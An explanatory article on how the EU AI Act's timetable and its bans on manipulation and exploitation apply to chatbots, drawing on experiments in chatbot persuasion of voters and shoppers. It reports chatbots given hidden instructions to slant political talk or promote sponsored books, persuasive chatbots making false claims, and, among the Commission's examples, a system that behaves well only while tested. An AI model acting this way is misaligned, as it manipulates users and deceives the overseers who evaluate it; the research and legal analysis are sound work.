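# The EU AI Act and language models that influence consumers and voters

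## How the AI Act is organised and when its rules apply

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. A second regulation amended it in July 2026. The Act covers AI in medical devices, border control and everyday products such as chatbots. If a person in Lyon asks a chatbot which of two loans to take, and later which party to vote for, which of the Act's rules apply to the answers?

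Which of the AI Act's rules apply to a chatbot depends less on its answers than on who built it, what they built it for, and the date. The Act contains no general duty to give good advice. A company does not breach the Act merely because its chatbot misreads a table of fees and recommends the more expensive loan. The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, and both are usually relevant to a chatbot.

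### Rules for systems and rules for models

An AI system is a working software product that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as text or recommendations, that can influence the world. The rules for a system depend on what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, sorts systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The second covers high-risk systems, whose makers must manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The third covers systems with transparency duties. It normally includes chatbots, because people must be able to learn that they are talking to a machine. The fourth covers all other systems, which are largely free of rules under the Act. When the Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, it estimated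 that this last group would make up 85% of all AI systems.

A product can fall under more than one of these levels, although the pyramid usually used to depict them suggests otherwise. A chatbot has transparency duties because it converses with people, and the ban on manipulation can also apply to it. The Commission makes the same point about AI agents, programs that carry out actions such as placing an order. Agents have no category of their own, and their makers may need to build in safeguards to avoid breaching the bans.

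Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose, meaning the use that its maker specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Software that a bank uses to score loan applicants is on the high-risk list, but a chatbot that tells applicants which loan looks cheaper has a different purpose. The list also includes systems meant to influence how people vote, but the maker of an all-purpose chatbot is unlikely to name that as its purpose.

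A general-purpose AI model is a trained component that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video from text and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The rules for models bind only the company that provides the model. It must document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. None of these basic duties concerns the model's effect on people's opinions or purchases. Only the extra duties for the most capable models, those that carry systemic risk, cover manipulation.

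### Who is responsible for one chatbot

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider is anyone who develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Both definitions are in Article 3. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the article's current wording.

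Suppose one company trains a model, adds an interface, instructions and filters, and opens the resulting chatbot to the public. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs ahead of a law's articles, and *Recital 97* says that a model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. (The official text is published online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.) Under the same recital, a company that puts its own model into its own product has a provider's duties for both the model and the system. The company that runs the chatbot is also its deployer, and the person in Lyon who asks it about a loan at home is not, so every duty in this case falls on one company. If a mortgage broker uses the same chatbot to prepare advice for clients, the broker is a deployer too.

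Suppose a lender rents access to that model. It writes standing instructions for the chatbot, connects its own price list and puts the result on its website under its own brand. The lender is the provider of the system and, because it also runs the chatbot, its deployer. The company that trained the model is the provider of the model only. The same applies to a shop that builds a shopping assistant this way, or a political party that builds a chatbot on its manifesto.

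Small changes in the arrangement can change who has which duties. A party that hires a software firm to build the chatbot but launches it under the party's name is the provider, since the definition covers those who have a system developed for them. If the party subscribes to a finished product that carries the vendor's name, the vendor is the provider and the party is a deployer. The party is also a deployer when its staff draft leaflets with an ordinary commercial chatbot. A campaign volunteer who does this at home is harder to classify, because the exemption covers "purely personal" activity and canvassing for a party may not qualify.

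Many businesses also train a rented model further on their own material, but this rarely makes them providers of the model. The Commission treats a business that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the extra training used more than a third as much computation as the original training. It accepts that few modifications currently reach that level.

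The distinction between model and system is less clear than these examples suggest. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) examines existing definitions because laws such as the AI Act give model providers and system providers different obligations. It finds that terms from earlier kinds of machine learning don't fit today's language models well. The distinction matters a good deal for influence on users. If a chatbot favours the lender's loans because the lender instructed it to, the cause is in the system, and the lender is the obvious party to hold responsible. If a political leaning comes from training, the cause is in the model, and every product built on that model may inherit it. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a bias comes from the system or the model.

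The Act applies to providers that place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people use a system's output in the EU. Chatbots released under a free and open-source licence are still subject to the bans and transparency duties. EU consumer and data protection law continues to apply alongside the Act, so a chatbot that complies with the Act may still be unlawful.

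### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much influence on what people buy and how they vote is acceptable. Persuasion gives people reasons, or appeals openly to their feelings, in a way they can notice, weigh and reject. For example, a chatbot might point out that a fixed-rate loan protects a household if interest rates rise. Deception works by creating a false belief, such as when the chatbot invents a fee for the rival loan or tells a voter that a party has dropped a promise it still holds.

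Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, and it can do so using only true statements. For example, if a user has mentioned a fear of eviction, a chatbot could bring it up every time they hesitate over a loan.

The lines between persuasion, manipulation and deception are not always clear in practice, and they can depend on what the user knows. A chatbot that lists only one party's strengths is engaging in one-sided persuasion if the user knows that the party runs it. If the chatbot presents itself as a neutral voting guide, the same list is much closer to manipulation, and the claim of neutrality is itself deceptive.

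The Act does not define manipulation or deception, although Article 3 defines seventy other terms, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation". Since July 2026, Article 5, which contains the bans, has included a sentence on what does not count as manipulation, but it concerns the editing of intimate images. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the aim of the bans on manipulation and exploitation as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

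The Commission's Article 5 guidelines of February 2025 fill part of the gap. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* that they are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". According to the law firm Wiggin in *EU AI ACT*, the distinction depends on transparency, respect for the person's autonomy, compliance with other laws, and consent where the law requires it. Personalised recommendations from a transparent algorithm are an example of lawful persuasion, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. By these criteria, a lender's chatbot can probably recommend the lender's own loans, provided the customer can see whose chatbot it is and the figures are right.

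The guidelines do not require human intent for deception, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). This differs from ordinary speech, where deception implies that somebody meant to deceive, which is a difficulty with chatbots because there may be no such person.

### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, mainly because the high-risk rules were due to start before the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives both delays as grounds for postponement. The Commission wanted the rules' start date to depend on its own finding that the standards were available. Parliament and the Council of member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas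 recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. It postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as credit scoring, by sixteen months. It also widened the AI Office's supervision of AI systems and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It left the wording of the bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged.

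The amended Article 113 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 113*) sets the dates when the Act's rules start to apply. Article 111 adds transitional periods for products already on the market.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI ("AI literacy"), and the original bans, including those on manipulation and exploitation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; penalties for breaching the bans |
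| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, including notice that a chatbot is a machine; Commission enforcement of the model duties, with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on intimate images and child abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI output for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including credit scoring and systems meant to influence elections |
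| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Guides from before July 2026 usually give 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses. That date no longer holds.

Some of the Act's duties applied before they could be enforced. The bans applied for six months before they became enforceable in August 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. For model providers the gap was a year, because Article 113 delayed Article 101, which provides for fines on them.

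The extra time for older models may cover more products than the table suggests. The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large training run as one model, whatever their names. A chatbot launched in 2026 may therefore run on a model that legally dates from before August 2025 and whose provider has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission concedes that telling whether a model is legally new or old may require technical details that are not public.

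When the person in Lyon asks in December 2026, the bans on manipulation and exploitation apply to whoever provides or deploys the chatbot, however old the product is. The provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The company behind the model also has its own duties, but if the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, these start on 2 August 2027. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, even to the bank whose software scores the loan application, and they will still not apply when France elects a president in spring 2027.

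Listed systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A campaign tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change significantly. It is hard to say how long that would be for software built on a language model, which developers tend to update every few months.

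## What experiments show about chatbots' influence on voters and buyers

The Act's bans on manipulation matter in practice only if chatbots can change what people decide. Since 2025 researchers have tested this on roughly 100,000 people, most of them in the United Kingdom and the United States. A chatbot that argues openly for a political position shifts opinions more than campaign advertising usually does, although most of the shift fades within months. A chatbot that slipped political arguments into everyday conversations had very little effect. Shoppers have been much easier to steer, probably because they come to the chatbot for a recommendation.

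Chatbots influence decisions in four ways, and a rule that covers one may not cover another. In open argument, the user can see that the chatbot is arguing for one side. With covert slant, the chatbot appears neutral but its answers favour one side. The third way is false claims, which can accompany either of the first two. The fourth, selection or ranking, requires no argument because the chatbot's list limits what the user considers. One conversation can combine several of these. For example, a lender's chatbot might name only three loans, put the lender's own first and falsely say that the other two carry a fee.

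### Open argument about politics

Most experiments on political persuasion have the same structure. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, or their preference between two candidates, from 0 to 100. They chat with a language model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and then they rate again. A control group chats about something neutral or has no conversation. The effect is the difference between the groups, in points on the scale.

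The largest of these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It had 19 models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points in conversation, compared with 6.9 points when it wrote a 200-word message on the same kind of issue. A month after people had talked to another model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

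Models were most persuasive when they offered facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to supply information and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

The model's size mattered less than its later training. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in that training were 3.5 points apart, about twice the gain the researchers would expect from ten times the computing power. The researchers also made a small open-source model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by adding a second model that picked the most convincing of several draft replies. A model that small would probably fall outside the Act's manipulation duties for model providers.

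Experiments during real elections found smaller shifts, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans took part, and support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points, according to Vargiu and Nai's summary in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). About a third of that increase remained a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign ads. Vargiu and Nai write that political advertising usually changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

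The same team ran the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before the 2025 elections there. Opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The shift also reached double digits in an experiment with about 500 participants on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. Voters know far less about such a question than about Donald Trump, which may explain much of the difference. Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results apply only to open persuasion.

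*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots are more persuasive than skilled people, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Compared with a chat on a non-political topic, random online workers moved opinions on UK policies by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The chatbots beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for hours.

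The researchers then gave the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the chatbot and see what it would have written in their place, but the debaters remained about four points behind. The gap closed only when the researchers made the chatbot write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater needed about a minute and a half to write 54. The chatbot made around 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of material it can present, and may not carry over to speech.

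In September 2026 the team asked participants for their opinions again, a median of ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### False claims

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 chatbot claims and rated 81% as accurate. Accuracy fell when they tried to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to pack its answers with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature combined would move people by 15.9 points on average, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

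The falsehoods seem to be more a by-product of the persuasion than its cause. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

In a contest between chatbots and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as strongly associated with a change of opinion as accurate ones. They also found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied. Regulators therefore can't rely on users to catch errors, and a rule aimed only at false claims would leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

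In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stay factual. An AI model did most of the fact-checking. On a set of news articles, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and better than the professionals agreed with each other. But it also lowered scores for opinion. One paragraph praising Harris's transparency scored 0 out of 100, largely because the model rated it as subjective and biased. The accuracy gap between the two sides may therefore reflect one-sidedness as well as factual error.

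### Covert slant in everyday conversation

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and users noticed at once. A more careful company could try to influence its users less obviously. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that would work.

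Researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

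The hidden instructions shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effect of the hidden instructions was just detectable, at about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

One reason is that participants seldom saw the arguments. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and technology, but it came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw an argument. Those who did typically read about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

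Timing also affects the comparison. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument might have been weeks old when they measured its effect. Among participants who had an opening for such an argument in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the effect of open persuasion, so timing explains only part of the difference. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings read over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

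The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less willing to keep using it, but trusted it as much and wrote to it about as often. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

A smaller test within the same project found a larger effect. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them and gave the rest a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions about five times as much, in standardised terms, as the eight weeks on basic income did, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Hidden instructions can evidently change opinions once the conversation is about the relevant subject. Getting the conversation onto that subject is the hard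 part in politics, but people who ask a chatbot what to buy raise the subject themselves.

### Steering shoppers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

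| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

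Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores.

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot did not significantly change how often shoppers chose sponsored books, as long as the chatbot described all the books neutrally. Shoppers chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot promoted them, and this held for all five models. Much of the promotion consisted of playing down unsponsored books, either by attaching caveats or by describing them in a flat sentence or two. These two tactics were the best predictors of a sponsored choice. The chatbots rarely made up information, so a shopper could get a mostly truthful answer and still choose the book the seller wanted to promote.

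The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with the "Sponsored" label was not statistically significant, even though the researchers had also warned participants in advance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the word "Sponsored" but didn't connect it to the way the chatbot was talking. A user can skip an advertisement on a search page because it is a separate item, whereas a chatbot's promotion is part of its advice.

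To test how much participants cared about their choice, the researchers offered each of them one dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion created real conviction, but most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book worth about seven dollars. Someone who hardly minds which book they get is easier to steer than someone choosing a mortgage, and the experiment did not test expensive purchases. When participants learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced sales talk, and hardly at all in the search group.

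Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, they were no worse on average than the others. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can divert choices, but not whether the shoppers lost anything as a result. Tests on models alone suggest that shoppers could. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up earlier research in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator. In the newer tests, a short request from the user, such as one for a comparison table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models and to zero in two from OpenAI, though this only helps people who know to ask.

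Salvi and colleagues describe major companies experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, although the industry had earlier called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". The models are expensive to run, and revenue has not kept up with use. According to industry figures the paper cites, 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. A labelled advertisement beside an answer differs from a chatbot that disparages competing products. The book experiment measured what hidden sales instructions can do, but it offers no evidence that any large chatbot has them.

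### Which options a chatbot names

The book experiment suggests that putting an option first has a modest effect when the others remain visible. Leaving options out may be more serious. In *AP warns* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters to parties. It published the results about a week before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025.

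The Dutch privacy watchdog gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok simulated voter profiles based on the positions of Dutch parties, according to *Dutch regulator warns voters off AI chatbots after tests show skew* (Particle News). The top recommendation was one of the same two parties in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the far-right PVV accounted for 30% of top recommendations and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA for 25%. The centre-right CDA almost never appeared, even when a profile matched its positions exactly, according to *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

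Polls gave the two favoured parties just over a third of the vote, according to Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*. That comparison is useful but limited, because a voting aid should follow a person's answers and ignore the polls. The failure to name the CDA for a CDA profile is stronger evidence of skew. The authority attributed the skew to the way the systems work and did not accuse anyone of partisan intent. This matters for what the bans require, which later sections discuss.

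The Dutch test involved no actual voters, so it cannot show that anyone voted differently. In a survey that month, covered in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, against 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, which found that requests for a voting recommendation made up only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. This is compatible with the survey because Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations rather than people, and a voter needs to ask only once.

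For products, there is some evidence from ordinary use. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) matched consenting users' browsing records to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After a chatbot recommended a brand the user had shown no recent interest in, the chance that the user searched for it on Google rose by 4.3 percentage points, and the chance that they visited the brand's own site rose by 2.4 points. A passing mention had less than half that effect. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a marketing firm. They observed behaviour without running an experiment, so something else about these users could explain part of the rise.

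### From an opinion to a vote or a purchase

The number of votes changed by a three-point shift on a 100-point scale depends on how many people start close enough to the middle for a small shift to change their choice. Someone whose support for a candidate moves from 20 to 23 will almost certainly vote as before, so a three-point shift doesn't mean that three in a hundred people change their vote.

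On an unfamiliar issue, that can be a lot of people. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues converted this to 21 percentage points by counting support for the payment as a yes vote and any other answer, including neutral, as a no. A move from neutral to mildly favourable therefore counted as a changed vote. Few voters are close to neutral about the parties in a national election.

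Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland the equivalent differences were between 6 and 10 points. Each figure compares two opposing chatbots, so the effect of one chatbot alone is smaller. In the US experiment, the chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters say they were somewhat more likely to vote, an effect that a scale of candidate preference would not measure. Participants gave all these answers in a survey minutes after the conversation.

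*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not gather the most signatures. Packing in information changed opinions the most but raised signing the least. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

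Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar short-term effect on donations. Participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chatbot raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the donations came from a small bonus. None of these studies observed anyone casting a ballot or buying something with their own money.

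### How far the sceptical reading goes

For politics, the sceptics have a good case. The large effects come from people whom researchers paid to spend about ten minutes on a political argument. Few people do that outside the laboratory. In the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, about half a percent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. People who do raise politics tend to be the most engaged, and their views are hard to change. They also hear from the other side. Velez and colleagues chose an issue because people's opinions on it were weak, yet eight weeks of covert effort to change those opinions had almost no effect. They would expect even less effect in a high-profile election.

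That experiment does not rule out larger effects. Its hidden instructions were deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the model to persuade, which a determined company could do. Even a shift of about a point can decide a close election. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated open conversations add up or fade each time.

Fading limits a chatbot's influence much less when people are buying something. A changed opinion about tax policy has to last until polling day to affect a vote, but a shopper may buy within minutes of the recommendation, when the effect is strongest. A voter who asks a chatbot for advice on the way to the polling station may also act before the effect fades.

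## The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people

A chatbot can change what somebody believes or buys without breaching the AI Act's bans. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulative and deceptive AI, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Each ban applies only when several conditions are all met, and most chatbots are unlikely to meet the condition of significant harm. The word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) is the hardest to apply, because a chatbot can learn to manipulate users without anyone at the company intending it.

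| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The same |
| What the system does | Deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Exploits vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" |
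| Behaviour | Has the objective or effect of materially distorting it, "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | Has the objective or effect of materially distorting it |
| Decision | One that people "would not have otherwise taken" | No such words |
| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely, to that person or another person |

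The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025, "the Article 5 guidelines") divide this wording into four conditions for each ban. The Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique or exploitation to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition. A ban applies only if every condition is met.

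The European Commission says in its guidelines that all the bans in Article 5 should be read narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines. But it also calls for a "comprehensive approach to protection" when authorities judge how serious a harm is, and for precaution with vulnerable groups. In a borderline case, a company and a regulator could therefore both cite the guidelines in their favor.

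### Supplying or using the system

A company places an AI system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU as part of a business. The European Commission counts access through a website, a cloud service or a programming interface as supply. Putting a system into service includes building it for one's own use. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission reads the term as covering any point in the system's life and including unforeseeable misuse.

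Suppose a lender rents a language model and instructs its chatbot to bring up a customer's fear of eviction whenever the customer hesitates over a loan. The lender is using an AI system, and it can't defend itself by pointing out that the model company's terms forbid such instructions. The Act's exemption for personal use does not extend to crime, so the Act still covers a fraudster who uses a chatbot to run a romance scam from home.

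The bans also apply to general-purpose chatbots, whatever purpose the provider has stated. The European Commission expects providers to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation and misuse, prohibit such uses in their terms, and give deployers suitable instructions. The bans continue to apply after launch, so a lawful chatbot can become a banned one if an update makes it more manipulative.

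Research is largely exempt. Developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before release, and the Act does not cover systems that exist solely for scientific research, such as the European Commission's example of studies of how people react to deceptive AI. A European repeat of the eight-week experiment with hidden political arguments would probably be exempt, since the researchers built that chatbot only to study persuasion. The exemption would not cover a company that tests a new sales technique on its paying customers without telling them.

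### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

The European Commission treats subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques as alternatives, so a system needs to use only one of them to meet this part of the ban. The typical subliminal techniques it describes are images that flash past too quickly to notice and sounds hidden under other sounds. A chatbot that speaks could use hidden sounds, but a text conversation has no obvious equivalent.

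However, the Commission's list of subliminal techniques also includes "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest. In the book experiment, chatbots promoted sponsored titles partly by describing the others in a flat sentence or two. If that counts as misdirection, the subliminal category covers a good deal of ordinary text. The Commission's interpretation also covers influence on people's values and opinions, a criterion that the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective and hard to apply.

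The European Commission considers techniques manipulative if they are "designed or objectively aim to influence, alter, or control" behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. They usually work through cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses an individual's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them. The lender's repeated reminders of eviction fit this description well.

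The bans may still protect a person who notices the pressure. Recital 29, which explains both bans, covers people who are aware of an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist it. For example, a companion chatbot might say it will be heartbroken each time its user tries to log off. The user may recognize this as a guilt tactic and stay anyway.

The European Commission describes deceptive techniques as false or misleading information that has the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. A clear example is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a relative in trouble. A more unusual one is a system that detects when it is being tested, behaves well during the test and then reverts to its earlier behaviour. This deceives the testers, while the harm falls on users who never saw the deception. The Commission says only that such behaviour may be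 prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely. The ban also requires a distorted decision, which in this case would presumably have to be the decision to release the system.

### Distorted behaviour and the decision that follows

The European Commission takes "appreciably impairing" to mean that a person loses a substantial part of their ability to make an informed and independent choice, so a minor nudge is not enough. It says an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Hardly anyone who talks to a chatbot knows how it might affect their behaviour, so a strict reading would make nearly every decision taken with a chatbot's help uninformed, which can't be what the Commission means.

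The test is based partly on EU consumer law. An authority asks whether the technique is likely to impair the judgement of an average member of the group it targets. When manipulation is too personalised for that average to be useful, the authority may consider a particular individual instead. Because a chatbot writes each reply for one user, this fallback may become the usual method for language models.

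The law requires either an "objective" or an "effect", not both. The objective is distinct from the system's official purpose, and the European Commission accepts that a system can have an implicit objective that nobody programmed. Its example of an effect without intent is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water. Even if the provider wanted users to be healthy, the ban applies if it is reasonable to expect that certain users will follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and the provider has not taken suitable preventive measures.

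Article 5(1)(a) also requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. If the lender's chatbot merely leaves a customer thinking worse of a rival bank, the ban does not yet apply. The customer has to do something as a result, such as sign the loan. The Commission's account of impaired judgement includes how people form opinions and beliefs, but the article still requires a decision.

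The European Commission thinks the ban can apply even if nobody has actually taken that decision. By analogy with consumer law, it considers it enough that the system is capable of distorting behaviour and that there are sufficient signs it is likely to do so. A company could argue against this reading because the article applies "reasonably likely" to the harm but not to the decision, where it refers to "causing" people to take it. But if courts required an actual decision, authorities could rarely act before somebody had been manipulated, which would be at odds with a law meant to keep dangerous products off the market. The Commission's reading is therefore probably better, though it rests more on the law's purpose than on its wording.

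### How much harm is significant

Recital 29 concerns harm to people's physical or psychological health and their financial interests. The Act doesn't define "significant" harm or set a threshold for it in euros. The European Commission suggests looking at how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It also considers how different harms combine.

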